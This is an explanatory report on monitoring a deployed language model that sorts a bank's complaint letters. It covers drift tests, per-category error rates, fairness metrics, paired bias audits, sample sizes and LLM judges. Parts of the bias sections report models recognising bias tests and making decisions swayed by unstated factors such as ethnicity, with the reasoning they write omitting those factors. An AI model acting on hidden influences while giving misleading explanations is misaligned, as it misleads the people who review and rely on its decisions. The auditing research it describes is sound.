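This test is slower to detect a rise in errors after a long good period. After 1,000 letters at a 6% error rate, the stake would typically have shrunk to about a billionth of its starting value, and a rise to 12% would then take more than 900 further letters to detect. The bank can start a new bet every month, but each new bet has its own 5% chance of a false alarm. *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (2025) develops a betting test for streams that may shift repeatedly. It acknowledges that no such test can guarantee good future performance without assumptions about what kind of shift will occur.

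### Measured losses over time

Published measurements of a deployed language model losing accuracy on a company's own traffic are hard to find. Anthropic's 2025 serving faults are well documented, but they originated with the provider. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US standards agency NIST, drew on three workshops and 87 papers. It found that validated monitoring methods were still at an early stage and listed drift detection among the open problems.

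Bajaj classified 36 publicly documented AI failures and found only four cases of model drift, a class that covers undisclosed provider updates, changing inputs and overlong contexts. In two of the four, no alert fired and people discovered the problem through an audit, a review or a complaint. The median time to detection was 120 hours. Four cases are too few to generalise from, and the collection cannot include failures that nobody noticed.

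A clearer measurement tracks accuracy over a long conversation rather than over months. In *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*, Şenol (2026) had three models track quantities such as budgets and stock levels over 100 turns, with one exact answer to check at each turn. Accuracy fell from about 0.6 to 0.1 within twenty turns, although the questions did not get harder. The replies remained much more coherent and consistent than accurate, and repeated replies to the same question became more alike.

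Five standard detectors, including CUSUM, gave no reliable early warning in all three models (GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3 70B and Gemma 3 12B), partly because one conversation of 100 turns is too short to reveal any but very large drops. Newer models may do better. The bank's sorter avoids this problem because it reads each letter separately, but a chat assistant that handles a long dispute might not. Accuracy was 0.52 to 0.59 higher when Şenol replaced the conversation history with a correct summary of the current state.

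More evidence exists for conventional models trained on one task. *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?* (2026) followed a fraud detector over four successive periods. Its F1 score, which combines the share of frauds it catches with the share of its alarms that are correct, fell from 0.27 to 0.20. Retraining raised the final score only to 0.22. In *From Competition to Collaboration* (2026), the performance of a model that classifies questions from the Stack Exchange forums declined gradually over a year, and retraining the model every 13 weeks largely restored it.

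Researchers disagree about whether such decline always happens. *Large language models require a new form of oversight* states that task-specific models in healthcare always degrade, because patients change while the training data stay the same. It argues that monitoring designed for this expected decline does not suit language models. *High Time for Pathology AI* calls decline a risk rather than a certainty, although it cites a study that found decline in 91% of 128 model-dataset combinations.

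*Drift Happens* (2026) found that the models with the best accuracy at launch often declined among the fastest. Models built on a frozen pretrained encoder, a component that processes text or images and stays fixed during training, declined more slowly. A fixed language model resembles the frozen-encoder models, but it can still become outdated when a bank introduces new products or rules.

### Drift without loss, and loss without drift

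Brom and Weigang (2026), in *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, changed a stream of 9,000 short requests partway through and measured the effect on Laya, a small open-weight model that chooses among options listed by the user. The figures cover the requests it handled without passing them to a person:

| Change in the stream | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|
| Requests on new topics | −6.0 points |
| Portuguese replaced by English | +0.1 points |
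| Labels of two pairs of intents swapped | −9.5 points |

A test of word frequencies would certainly flag the harmless switch to English, but no test of the requests alone could detect the swapped labels, which did the most harm. Bajaj calls a failure "structural" when nothing in the available signals could distinguish it from normal operation. The errors that follow the bank's new rule on tricked customers are structural for a monitor that records only letters and outputs. They become visible only after someone labels letters under the new rule.

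Hospital data can also drift without harming a model's performance. In *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels*, Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025) trained a model on records from before 2018 to predict whether patients would die within 14 days. Later records differed from the earlier ones, but the model's performance hardly changed, so an alarm about the difference would have been false for anyone concerned with accuracy. When they instead trained a model on younger adults and tested it on older ones, performance fell clearly and every detector they tried raised an alarm.

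The paper's own method looks for inputs on which slightly different versions of a model disagree. It raised few false alarms on the later records, but it requires training part of the model, which a bank using a closed model cannot do.

### How well alarms predicted a loss

The few direct comparisons suggest that a drift alarm is weak evidence that accuracy has fallen. Nguyen and colleagues tested detectors on three shifts known to reduce accuracy, with a false-alarm rate of 10%. Given 50 cases, a version of MMD detected the shift in 27% of trials on heart-disease records, 69% on tissue images and 5% on everyday photographs, which is no better than chance.

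A well-chosen signal can do better. *Privacy-Preserving Intent Fulfilment and Assurance for 6G RAN* (2026) monitored four telephone networks and found that the network whose traffic patterns shifted most in the first week also had the sharpest drop in detection performance. Another stream of data from the same network showed no change. This is a promising example more than a general finding, because the study covered only four networks and the alarm level was chosen after the results were known.

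Monitors that use labels can also fail if they get too few. In Brom and Weigang's experiment, three standard monitors followed the errors in a random 5% of the decisions that Laya made alone. DDM compares the error rate with its lowest level so far, ADWIN compares older and newer results, and Page-Hinkley is closely related to CUSUM. Alarms could lead to retraining, and the average number of retrainings per stream shows how well each monitor distinguished harmful changes from no change:

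| Monitor | No change | New topics | Swapped labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDM | 2.0 | 2.2 | 2.1 |
| ADWIN | 0.0 | 0.9 | 0.0 |
| Page-Hinkley | 0.2 | 1.2 | 1.0 |

DDM triggered almost as many retrainings when nothing had changed as when accuracy had fallen. ADWIN caused no false alarms but never responded to the swapped labels. Page-Hinkley distinguished these cases best. These results depend on the settings Brom and Weigang chose, but all three monitors used the same labels.

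Brom and Weigang's monitor was slow because it received few labels, about 25 from each window of 500 requests. When it did trigger retraining, it typically first did so 1,924 requests after the new topics appeared and 2,792 requests after the labels were swapped. If the bank labelled 25 random letters a day, the betting test would need about five days to detect a doubling of the overall error rate. The sample would include only about one discrimination letter every four days, so a doubling of errors in that category alone could go unnoticed for months.

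## How are bias and errors in a single category found?

Suppose the bank's model, which found 90 of each day's 100 discrimination complaints at launch, now finds only 60. If it handles the other 9,900 letters as before, overall accuracy falls from 94.0% to 93.7%. The model makes 30 more errors a day, which is only slightly more than the typical variation of about 24 around its usual daily count of 600. The bank has to measure performance on discrimination complaints separately to see the fault.

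### Precision and recall

A confusion matrix counts letters by their right category and by the category the system gave them. The bank's full matrix has eight rows and eight columns. For a single category, four numbers are enough:

| | Filed under discrimination | Filed elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Letters about discrimination | 60 | 40 |
| All other letters | 30 | 9,870 |

Recall ($R$) is the share of letters about discrimination that the system finds. Precision ($P$) is the share of letters filed under discrimination that belong there:

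$$R = \frac{60}{60+40} = 60\%, \qquad P = \frac{60}{60+30} \approx 67\%$$

At launch, the discrimination team received 90 letters that belonged to it and the same 30 that didn't, so precision was 75%. The full matrix also shows which categories the 40 missing letters went to. If 31 of them are under "fees", staff can search there first.

Overall accuracy is the average of the categories' recalls, weighted by volume:

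$$A = \sum_c \frac{n_c}{n}\,R_c$$

Here $n_c$ is the number of letters in category $c$, and $n$ is the total. Discrimination has a weight of 1%, so a 30-point fall in its recall lowers accuracy by 0.3 points. A macro average gives all eight categories equal weight and would fall by 3.75 points. But a rise in another category's recall could offset that fall, so the bank should track each category separately. The bank should also track precision, because a model that filed every letter under discrimination would have 100% recall for that category.

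### Searching for unknown weak spots

The bank can calculate error rates by category, branch or product because it records them. It has no field for "mentions a guide dog". Slice discovery is the search for such groups, called slices. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) requires the average loss in a slice to exceed the overall average by a set margin:

$$\mathbb{E}[\ell \mid S = 1] > \mathbb{E}[\ell] + \epsilon$$

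For the bank, the loss $\ell$ is 1 for a misfiled letter and 0 otherwise, $S = 1$ marks the letters in the slice, and $\epsilon$ is the margin. A person should also be able to see what the letters in the slice have in common.

According to *BehaviorBox* (2025), early methods relied on recorded attributes, while later ones looked for clusters of similar cases with many errors. The bank could turn its labelled letters into embeddings, cluster them, and read the clusters with the highest error rates. It should include the correctly filed letters, because looking only at errors can make a typical group look like a weak spot. For example, if 60 of the day's 600 errors mention overdrafts, and so do 1,000 of all 10,000 letters, the error rate for overdraft letters is the usual 6%.

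Some faults appear only when two attributes combine. Suppose the error rate is 8% for older customers who use the web form and for younger customers who write on paper, and 4% for the other two combinations. If all four groups are the same size, the error rate is 6% for each age group and each channel, so checking one attribute at a time doesn't reveal the difference. With 20 yes-or-no attributes, there are 190 pairs and 1,140 sets of three. *CASPER* (2026), which uses slices to choose regression tests, describes methods that search all combinations above a minimum size and then remove redundant ones.

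People can also help to define a slice. In *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wald and colleagues, 2025), software selected errors from a toxic-comment classifier for people to label by whether they belonged to the same slice. On several slices, selecting the cases where the software's predictions were least certain gave competitive accuracy with 2–10% of the membership labels.

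### False findings from testing many slices

If the bank tests 200 slices at a 5% significance level, about 10 will look faulty even if none is. The worst slice's measured error rate will also tend to be higher than its true rate, because it ranked worst partly by chance.

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure limits the expected share of false findings to $q$. It sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest $k$ for which

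$$p_{(k)} \leq \frac{k}{m}\,q$$

and reports the first $k$ slices. Suppose the bank tests 100 slices with $q = 0.10$, and the smallest p-values are 0.0004, 0.0015, 0.004 and 0.02. Their limits are 0.001, 0.002, 0.003 and 0.004. If no later p-value meets its limit, the procedure reports the first two slices. A Bonferroni correction with a threshold of 0.05/100 would report only the first.

Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026), in *Measurement Under Selection*, tried another check, called JANUS. The auditor lists $L$ yes-or-no properties before seeing the errors, and software measures how much the error rate differs between cases with and without each property. It then shuffles the yes and no labels among the cases to create $K$ decoys, which have no real connection to the errors. For a threshold $\tau$, the estimated share of false findings is

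$$\widehat{\mathrm{FDP}}(\tau) = \frac{(L/K)\,D(\tau)}{R(\tau)}$$

where $R(\tau)$ and $D(\tau)$ count the real properties and the decoys that reach the threshold. Suppose the bank has 40 properties and 200 decoys, and 5 properties and 4 decoys show a difference of at least 8 points. Chance would then account for about 0.8 of the 5 findings, or 16%. To get below 10%, the bank has to raise the threshold. JANUS reports a property only if separate cases show a difference in the same direction of at least 10 points.

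Repantis and his co-authors had Claude Haiku 4.5 answer 160 questions by looking up codes in linked tables. Its error rate was 65% when a question needed a long chain of lookups and 7.5% otherwise. The audit method JANUS confirmed this pattern and five others, but it confirmed none on two public benchmarks. In simulations without any real pattern, JANUS reported at least one false pattern in 2.6% to 8.5% of audits. The standard Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, followed by the same second check, did so in 1.4% to 1.6%, which makes it the safer choice.

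Small audits also miss real faults. In simulations with 115 to 160 cases, Repantis and colleagues found that JANUS confirmed a true 15-point difference less than 10% of the time. The rate reached about 80% only when the difference was at least 36 points. If the bank checks 150 letters and finds no weak slice, that is little evidence that none exists.

### Why group measures can conflict

When the slices are groups of people, the bank can compare outcomes or errors across groups. If the bank also lets the model decide which complaints get an immediate refund, a group's selection rate is the share of the group that gets one. Since 1978, US agencies have used a rule of thumb for hiring that each group's selection rate should be at least four-fifths of the highest group's rate.

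In this example, the model refuses 10% of the people who deserve a refund and pays 10% of those who don't, in both groups:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Complaints | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| People who deserve a refund | 500 | 200 |
| Deserved refunds paid | 450 | 180 |
| Undeserved refunds paid | 50 | 80 |
| Selection rate | 50% | 26% |
| Precision | 90% | 69% |

The error rates are equal, but the ratio of selection rates is 0.52, far below four-fifths. To reach four-fifths without paying fewer people in group A, the bank would have to pay 400 people in group B. Only 200 people in group B deserve a refund, so at least 200 of the other 800 would also get one. Their error rate would be at least 25%, compared with 10% in group A.

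Alexandra Chouldechova showed in 2017 that the conflict is a matter of arithmetic:

$$\mathrm{FPR} = \frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{1-P}{P}\cdot R$$

FPR is the share of undeserving people who get a refund, and $p$ is the share of the group that deserves one. If $p$ differs between groups and the model makes mistakes of both kinds, then precision, recall and FPR cannot all be equal across the groups. The bank has to decide which differences matter. For sorting complaints, comparing error rates is the natural choice, since every customer wants the right team. For refunds, the bank should also ask who decided that only 200 people in group B deserved one. If staff who treated group B unfairly assigned those labels, the model will reproduce that unfairness even if its error rates are equal across groups.

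The four-fifths ratio also depends on which outcome the bank counts. If the model misfiles 6% of one group's letters and 12% of another's, it files 94% and 88% correctly. The ratio of those shares is 0.94, well above the 0.8 threshold, even though the second group's error rate is twice the first's.

Comparing more than two groups can also mislead, because the gap between the highest and lowest of six groups is naturally larger than the gap between two runs of the same test. Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026) prove in *AgentFairBench* that using the gap between runs as a measure of noise inflates the apparent disparity about 2.25 times when no true disparity exists.

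### When nobody has recorded the group

The bank may not know its customers' ethnicity or first language. It can ask a random sample of customers, or use software to infer their group from their names. Mistakes in the inference usually shrink the measured gap. For example, if the software correctly assigns 80% of each of two equally large groups, and its mistakes are unrelated to misfiling, a true gap of 10 points will be measured as 6.

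A language model may also return no label. *Who Gets Counted?* (2026) tested tools on 17,998 voters who had reported their own race. The model Haiku gave a race label to only 25.0% of the Black voters, and 67.2% of those labels were correct, so it identified 16.8% of all Black voters. Yet 95.8% of the people it labelled as Black had reported being Black, the highest precision of any tool. An audit based on these labels would leave out most Black customers, and the ones it included might not be typical.

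### Paired tests

Paired tests avoid this problem because the auditor assigns the group. The bank could take 1,000 real letters, send each one to the model with two different signatures, and count only the pairs in which the category changes. Suppose 30 letters go to the discrimination team only when the signature is Karen Hughes, and 10 only when it is Fatima Hussein. McNemar's test asks whether chance could explain the imbalance:

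$$\chi^2 = \frac{(|b - c| - 1)^2}{b + c} = \frac{(|30 - 10| - 1)^2}{40} \approx 9.0$$

If names made no difference, the result would exceed 3.84 only about 5% of the time. The bank should use many names for each group, because a name can also suggest age or social class.

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, ran this kind of test on 14 models, using 6,006 real US job adverts and 24,024 pairs of invented candidates per model. The models decided whether to offer each candidate a phone interview. These are four of the results:

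| Model | White minus Black | Men minus women |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo (2023) | +2.12 points | +1.92 points |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | −1.04 points | −2.12 points |
| Gemma 4 31B | −0.67 points | −0.18 points |
| GPT-5.4-mini (2026) | −0.14 points | +0.11 points |

GPT-3.5-turbo favoured White candidates slightly more than human employers did in a large field experiment, where the gap was 1.6 points. None of the models released since 2024 significantly favoured White or male candidates. Most favoured Black candidates, by up to 3.01 points, and women, by up to 5.80 points. GPT-5.4-mini showed no significant gap either way.

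Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, also found no clear effect of names in five current models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. The models rated, approved or ranked applications for hiring, loans and medical triage. None of the 36 planned comparisons was significant after correction. In disguised ranking tests, where the applications differed in quality, being listed first improved a candidate's rank by 0.11 places, an effect at least as large as any demographic effect they measured.

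The study gives reasons for caution about paired tests. When candidates in a ranking differed only in their names, the models always tied them. Asked later what the request was for, the models usually identified it as a bias test. But they also tied candidates who differed only in a hobby, so the ties do not show that the models were hiding a preference. Vohra and Ravikiran also found an error in one of their own checks. An apparent racial gap of 0.32 rating points shrank to 0.01 when both groups had the same applications. The bank should likewise compare names on the same letters, and put the letters in random order if the model is given several at once.

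### Results that depend on the prompt and the output

These small gaps came from short prompts, so they do not contradict the much larger gaps that Karvonen and Marks found with realistic prompts. The bank should test the exact prompt it uses, including the guidelines and retrieved documents.

The direction of a gap can also vary between outputs. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models were more likely to hire a woman than a man with the same résumé, but recommended paying her less. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) gave five models 2,484 résumés in male and female versions. The average salary estimate was 0.98% to 2.82% higher for the male version in every test. The versions also differed in wording, such as "decisive" for men and "empathetic" for women. Keita and colleagues separated the effect of this wording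 from that of the name, title and pronouns, which accounted for about a third to three-fifths of the gap where their effect was detectable. The recommended jobs leaned only slightly more towards management for the male versions.

An average can also hide effects in opposite directions. Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026), in *Bias in the Tails*, compared nearly a million résumé summaries in which the candidates' names varied. The facts stayed largely the same, but the praise and criticism varied, mostly in the most extreme summaries. When another model used those summaries to choose candidates, its choices were unstable in both directions, which an audit of average gaps might miss.

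Some models have shown large gaps against minority neighbourhoods in lending decisions. Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in the Reasons*, gave four small open models two versions of 8,373 real mortgage applications. The versions had the same applicant finances and differed only in the neighbourhood's minority share and relative income, with the two neighbourhood incomes kept close. In New York, Llama 3.1 8B refused 54.7% of applications when the neighbourhood was Hispanic and 34.0% when it was mostly White.

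Mistral 7B refused the two versions of the applications at almost the same rate but gave different reasons. Among New York applications that it refused in both versions, it cited "other", a reason an applicant can do little with, for 51.3% when the neighbourhood was Hispanic and 7.7% when it was White. A model specialised in finance cited credit history more often for some minority neighbourhoods, although the prompt contained no credit history.

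Telling the models to be fair did not reliably help. Llama 3.1 8B's average gap fell from 12.0 to 5.6 points when it was told to ignore the neighbourhood, but rose to 14.1 when it was told to act as a fair-lending examiner. Agarwal and colleagues caution that the prompts lacked credit scores and used a format the models were not trained on, which may have affected the results. Lenders are also more likely to use larger models. A lender could avoid the most obvious problem by leaving the minority share out of the prompt, though an address might still reveal it.

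### Writing style and customer service

In customer service, a customer's writing can suggest which group they belong to. *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms* (Harvey, Kizilcec and Koenecke, 2025) tested Amazon's shopping assistant, Rufus, with 720 questions in six varieties of English. Rufus incorrectly answered questions of the form "Is this jacket machine washable?" 6% of the time. When the questions left out "is", as is common in African American and Singaporean English, Rufus failed 69% of the time by searching for other products instead of answering. Software had rewritten the questions, so the test shows that Rufus handles this way of writing badly, but the effect on real speakers may differ. The bank can run a similar test without knowing which groups its customers belong to.

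*Same Facts, Different Remedy* (2026) comes closest to the bank's case. It had models decide consumer complaints written in different styles. The models gave slightly more generous remedies to complaints written in styles typical of older, college-educated or wealthier people, mainly because of vocabulary, grammar and politeness. Two versions of the same complaint led to different decisions about money 2.6% to 6.3% of the time. But the facts of the complaint mattered at least 49 times as much as its style, and most of the variation between versions had nothing to do with the writer's group.

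Rewriting every complaint in one standard style reduced GPT-4o-mini's education gap by 94% and its class gap by 87%. But it reversed two gaps in another system and did not make individual decisions more stable. The bank would have to test this remedy on its own model and check that the rewriting does not remove facts.

The bank may also want to vary details unrelated to ethnicity or gender. *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System* (2026) tests software that scores call-centre staff. The tests change an employee's past scores, or describe the caller as a "VIP customer", to see whether the score for the same call changes.

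### Factors missing from the model's reasoning

All these tests require someone to think of the factor first. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) automates this step and looks for factors that influence a model's decisions but do not appear as reasons in its written reasoning. The method needs only inputs and outputs, so it works on closed models.

Software groups a task's inputs into ten clusters by meaning and takes three examples from each. A language model reads these 30 inputs, without seeing the tested model's answers, and proposes factors that might matter, such as how formal an application sounds. It also writes instructions for adding and removing each factor. Another model uses these to make two versions of each input. A separate check, which removed 42% of the candidate factors, discards those whose versions also differ in other ways.

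The tested model then makes a yes-or-no decision on both versions and explains it. For a factor $c$, the pipeline compares two sets of inputs:

$$D^+ = \{x : M(x_c^+) = 1,\; M(x_c^-) = 0\}, \qquad D^- = \{x : M(x_c^+) = 0,\; M(x_c^-) = 1\}$$

Here $x_c^+$ and $x_c^-$ are the versions with and without the factor, and $M(x) = 1$ means yes. The pipeline reports the factor if McNemar's test finds a significant imbalance between the sets and the reasoning cites the factor in at most 30% of the cases where the decision changed. Merely repeating a fact from the application does not count as citing it. The pipeline also drops factors that the model often cites when given the original inputs.

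The pipeline tested between 79 and 152 factors for each task, so it used a Bonferroni correction. It started with 20 inputs per cluster and doubled the number at each stage. Stopping early when a result was already clear or no longer likely to become significant saved about a third of the queries.

Arcuschin and colleagues tested seven models: Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1, QwQ-32B, Grok 4.1 Fast, Gemini 2.5 Flash and two sizes of Gemma 3 (12B and 27B). The pipeline found these unmentioned influences:

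| Task | Inputs | Findings |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing candidates to interview | 1,336 | Five models favoured women, five favoured Black candidates and one favoured Spanish speakers |
| Approving loans | 2,500 | Five models favoured women, three favoured proficient English, two favoured formal writing, two favoured ethnic minorities and one favoured minority religions |
| Admitting students | 1,500 | Three models favoured women and four favoured ethnic minorities |

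The effects ranged from 1.5 to 6.0 percentage points. Every gender effect favoured women and every racial effect favoured minorities, as in Karvonen and Marks's hiring tests. The researchers suggest that safety training may have overcorrected, but they have no direct evidence of this.

In one pair of loan applications, a janitor reported an income of $156,564. Claude Sonnet 4 refused the loan when the application described him as Caucasian, explaining that the income was suspiciously high for a janitor. When the application described him as African American, the model approved the loan and described the same income as strong. Each explanation sounds reasonable alone, so a reviewer who read only one would have no reason to suspect that ethnicity mattered.

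This search misses factors that a model openly mentions, even if they have a large effect. In a follow-up hiring test, English proficiency changed the acceptance rate by 21.5 points, but the pipeline did not report it because the reasoning cited it 79% of the time. The pipeline found no biases for Grok in the admissions task, largely because Grok discussed most demographic factors openly. A bank looking for bias should keep the list of factors that the pipeline filters out and check their effects too.

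To test the pipeline, the researchers gave Gemma 3 27B secret instructions to favour certain factors. The pipeline found 34 of 40 such biases. It also correctly filtered out all 40 biases that the model had been told to state openly. In five repeat runs of the loan task with Gemma 3 12B, the pipeline found a gender effect every time and an English-proficiency effect four times.

Of the 52 reported effects, 17 have confidence intervals that include zero, so some of the smaller ones are uncertain. The rewritten versions may also change more than the intended factor, and the pipeline cannot find factors that the first language model does not propose. Some of the factors it finds may be legitimate criteria, as fluent English might be for a job, though it should not matter for a loan.

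### Bias that appears after launch

A system that passed these tests at launch can become biased without any change to its code. Suppose the model misfiles 12% of letters by second-language writers and 5.7% of the others. If the first group grows from 5% to 15% of customers, the gap stays the same, but three times as many of those customers have their letters misfiled. The gap may also widen if the new customers phrase their complaints differently from earlier ones. Writing habits change too. *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society* (2025) studied the spread of AI-assisted writing using 687,241 complaints to a US financial regulator. If mainly one group adopts AI assistance, the model may start to treat that group's letters differently.

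A model update can reverse the direction of a bias. In the tests by Gao and colleagues, OpenAI's models went from favouring White candidates by 2.12 points in 2023 to favouring Black candidates by 0.61 points in 2024, and had no significant gap in 2026. A correction designed for the 2023 model would have widened the 2024 model's gap. The bank should therefore rerun its paired tests and regression set whenever the model or prompt changes.

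The system's decisions can also distort the data that the bank later uses to check or train it. Suppose 40 of the day's 100 discrimination letters come from second-language writers, and the model finds only 24 of them. The other 16 go to the fees team, which answers the question about the charge and closes them as fees complaints. If the bank treats the closing category as the true label, its records show only 24 discrimination letters from this group, all filed correctly. The bank would then measure the model's recall for this group as 100%, when it is actually 60%.

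If the bank then trains a new model on these records, in which 40% of this group's discrimination letters are labeled "fees", the new model learns to repeat the error. Branches with many second-language customers also appear to have fewer discrimination complaints, so managers may investigate those branches less. Some customers may stop complaining after receiving an irrelevant reply, which lowers the recorded number further.

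Lending has a similar problem. A bank learns whether a borrower repays only if it grants the loan, so if a model wrongly refuses applicants from one neighbourhood, the bank will have no repayment records that show the error. For complaints, the bank can find misfiled letters by having people label a sample from every category, including letters the fees team has already closed, without showing them how the system filed each one.

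## How many cases must people check, and can another model share the work?

Measuring an error rate requires letters with known correct answers, and for complaints, people have to supply those answers. The bank decided that a complaint belongs under "fraud" if a scammer tricked the customer into making a transfer. Another language model can apply that rule, but only the bank's staff can say whether it applies the rule as the bank intends.

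Some labels may arrive after the provider has replaced the model. An ombudsman, for example, may take months to rule that a complaint was about discrimination. Rao and colleagues quote research that found labels for deployed systems "often delayed, costly, or entirely unavailable". If a trained reviewer needs three minutes per letter, labelling each day's 10,000 letters would take 500 hours, the work of more than 60 people. Expert labels are also hard to reproduce. *EuroExec* (2026), which tested language models on executives' decisions, notes that another panel would give different scores, and that an organisation may lose access to its experts before it wants to test the next model.

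### Agreement between labellers

Two reviewers can disagree about the letter from the customer with the foreign passport if one sees an allegation of discrimination and the other sees a dispute about £30. The bank can measure how often reviewers disagree by using double labelling, in which two people label the same letters without seeing each other's answers or the model's.

The share of letters on which they agree can be misleading when one answer is much more common than the other. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

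$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. Suppose two reviewers decide whether each of 200 letters alleges discrimination. Both say yes to 6 letters and no to 184, and each says yes to 5 letters that the other rejects. They agree on 95% of the letters. But each says yes to only 5.5% of the letters, so two people answering at random at that rate would agree on 89.6%. Kappa is (0.950 − 0.896) / (1 − 0.896), or about 0.52. By a common rule of thumb, a kappa from 0.41 to 0.60 means moderate agreement and one from 0.61 to 0.80 means substantial agreement.

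A low kappa often means that the written guidelines are unclear on some point. The reviewers should discuss the ten letters they disagreed on, and the bank should add a rule that settles them, for example that a customer need not state the link between a refusal and their nationality. The reviewers then label new letters to see whether kappa improves. A third person can settle the remaining disagreements. Having two people label each letter doubles the work, so the bank might do this for every possible discrimination complaint but only a tenth of the other letters.

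Wrong labels also distort measured accuracy. If 2% of the labels are wrong, and those errors are unrelated to the model's errors, a model that is right 94% of the time will appear to be right about 92% of the time.

Cheaper labellers may not save money. *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026) compared experts' ratings of summaries with those of crowd workers and a language model, Gemma 3. On a measure where zero means agreement no better than chance, the crowd scored −0.35 for consistency and Gemma 3 scored 0.65. Both disagreed with the experts about fluency.

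### Sample size for overall accuracy

The number of random cases needed to estimate a proportion is

$$n = \frac{z^2\,p(1-p)}{E^2} = \frac{1.96^2 \times 0.94 \times 0.06}{0.02^2} \approx 542$$

where $p$ is the expected accuracy, $E$ is the margin of error, and $z$ is 1.96 for 95% confidence. To estimate 94% accuracy to within 2 percentage points, the bank therefore has to label about 542 letters, or 27 hours of work. Halving the margin to 1 point takes four times as many, about 2,167. The total number of letters hardly matters as long as it is much larger than the sample.

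The letters must be a random sample. If staff label only the letters that customers complained about a second time, the error rate will look too high.

A sample of 542 letters would contain only about five discrimination complaints. To estimate a recall of 90% for that category to within 5 points, the bank would need 139 such complaints, which means labelling about 13,900 randomly chosen letters.

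With few cases, the margin of error also needs a better formula. Suppose the model finds 23 of 25 discrimination complaints. The usual formula gives a range from 81% to 103%, which is impossible. For small pass-or-fail samples, Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, recommends the Wilson interval:

$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

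Here $\hat p$ is the measured share, 92%. The formula gives a range from 75% to 98%, so the bank could not tell whether recall had fallen from 90% to 80%.

### Finding rare misses

Suppose again that recall for discrimination has dropped to 60%, and ignore false alarms. The day's 40 missed complaints are then among the 9,940 letters the model files elsewhere. If staff review 200 of those letters at random, they will find an average of 200 × 40 / 9,940, or 0.8, missed complaints. About 45% of the time they will find none. If they find none, the bank can rule out only that more than about 1.5% of these letters are missed complaints, or roughly 150 a day.

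Reviewers find more if they look where misses are likely. The counts of missed complaints in this table are invented, except for the 40:

| Where the 200 letters come from | Missed complaints there | Found on average |
|---|---|---|
| All 9,940 letters filed elsewhere | 40 | 0.8 |
| The 2,000 letters filed under "fees" | 31 | 3.1 |
| The 500 letters whose category had the lowest probability | 15 | 6.0 |
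| The 500 letters that keywords or a second model flagged | 30 | 12.0 |

Stratified sampling divides the letters into groups, such as the assigned categories, and draws a chosen number from each. The bank can take more from "fees" if most misses end up there, while still checking every category. Sampling uncertain cases requires token probabilities or repeated runs, and it overlooks letters the model misfiles with high confidence. Enrichment uses keywords or a second model to pick out letters more likely to contain what the bank is looking for. Keywords, like the scorecard, miss letters that use other words.

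Each of these methods has blind spots, so the bank should also review some letters outside the targeted group. Suppose staff review 100 of the 500 flagged letters and 100 of the other 9,440. They will typically find six missed complaints among the flagged letters and none among the rest. Six out of 200 is 3%, and applying that rate to all the letters would give about 300 missed complaints a day instead of 40, because half the sample comes from the letters most likely to be misfiled.

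Weights correct this. Each reviewed letter counts for the number of letters it represents:

$$\hat M = \sum_{i} \frac{m_i}{\pi_i}$$

Here $m_i$ is 1 if letter $i$ is a missed complaint and 0 otherwise, and $\pi_i$ is the chance that the letter was selected for review. A flagged letter had a chance of 100 in 500, so each missed complaint found among the flagged letters counts as 5. Any other letter had a chance of 100 in 9,440, so each missed complaint found there counts as 94.4. On average, the flagged letters contribute 30 to the estimate and the others 10, which gives the correct total of 40.

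A single day's estimate is still rough. It is 30 if staff find six misses among the flagged letters and none among the rest, but 124 if they also find one among the rest. The typical error is about 32, compared with 44 for a random sample of 200. If the miss rate stays the same, averaging over 20 days reduces the typical error to about 7. Enrichment is therefore much better at finding misfiled letters than at estimating how many remain.

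### LLM judges

An LLM judge could take over some of the grading. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) describes judges that compare two answers and judges that score one. The bank could give a judge each letter, the category assigned by its sorting model, and the handling guidelines, and ask for "pass" or "fail". The judge could grade all 10,000 letters every day, which the bank's staff cannot do.

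*LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 134 studies, nearly all from 2025 and early 2026. In the 13 studies with comparable figures, LLM judges agreed with experts on 66% to 96% of cases, with a median of 83%. Ten studies reported kappa, which ranged from 0.59 to 0.88. Judges did better on narrow tasks with explicit criteria than on open-ended ones such as counselling.

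Agreement also depends on the experts, who often disagree among themselves. Three studies measured this. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) had judges assess proposed scientific laws, *DeepSurvey* (2026) had them assess literature surveys, and *Leveraging a four-quadrant approach for evaluating Redpine Science* (2026) had them check which claims an answer contained.

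| Study | Kappa, judge and experts | Kappa, experts with one another |
|---|---|---|
| *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* | 0.77 to 0.84 | 0.62 to 0.91 |
| *DeepSurvey* | 0.65 | 0.70 |
| *Leveraging a four-quadrant approach for evaluating Redpine Science* | 0.55 and 0.59 | 0.48 |

The Redpine study drew no conclusion from the last row about whether the judges were adequate. Its researchers had decided in advance how well the experts must agree before their labels could show that a judge was adequate, and the experts fell short of that level.

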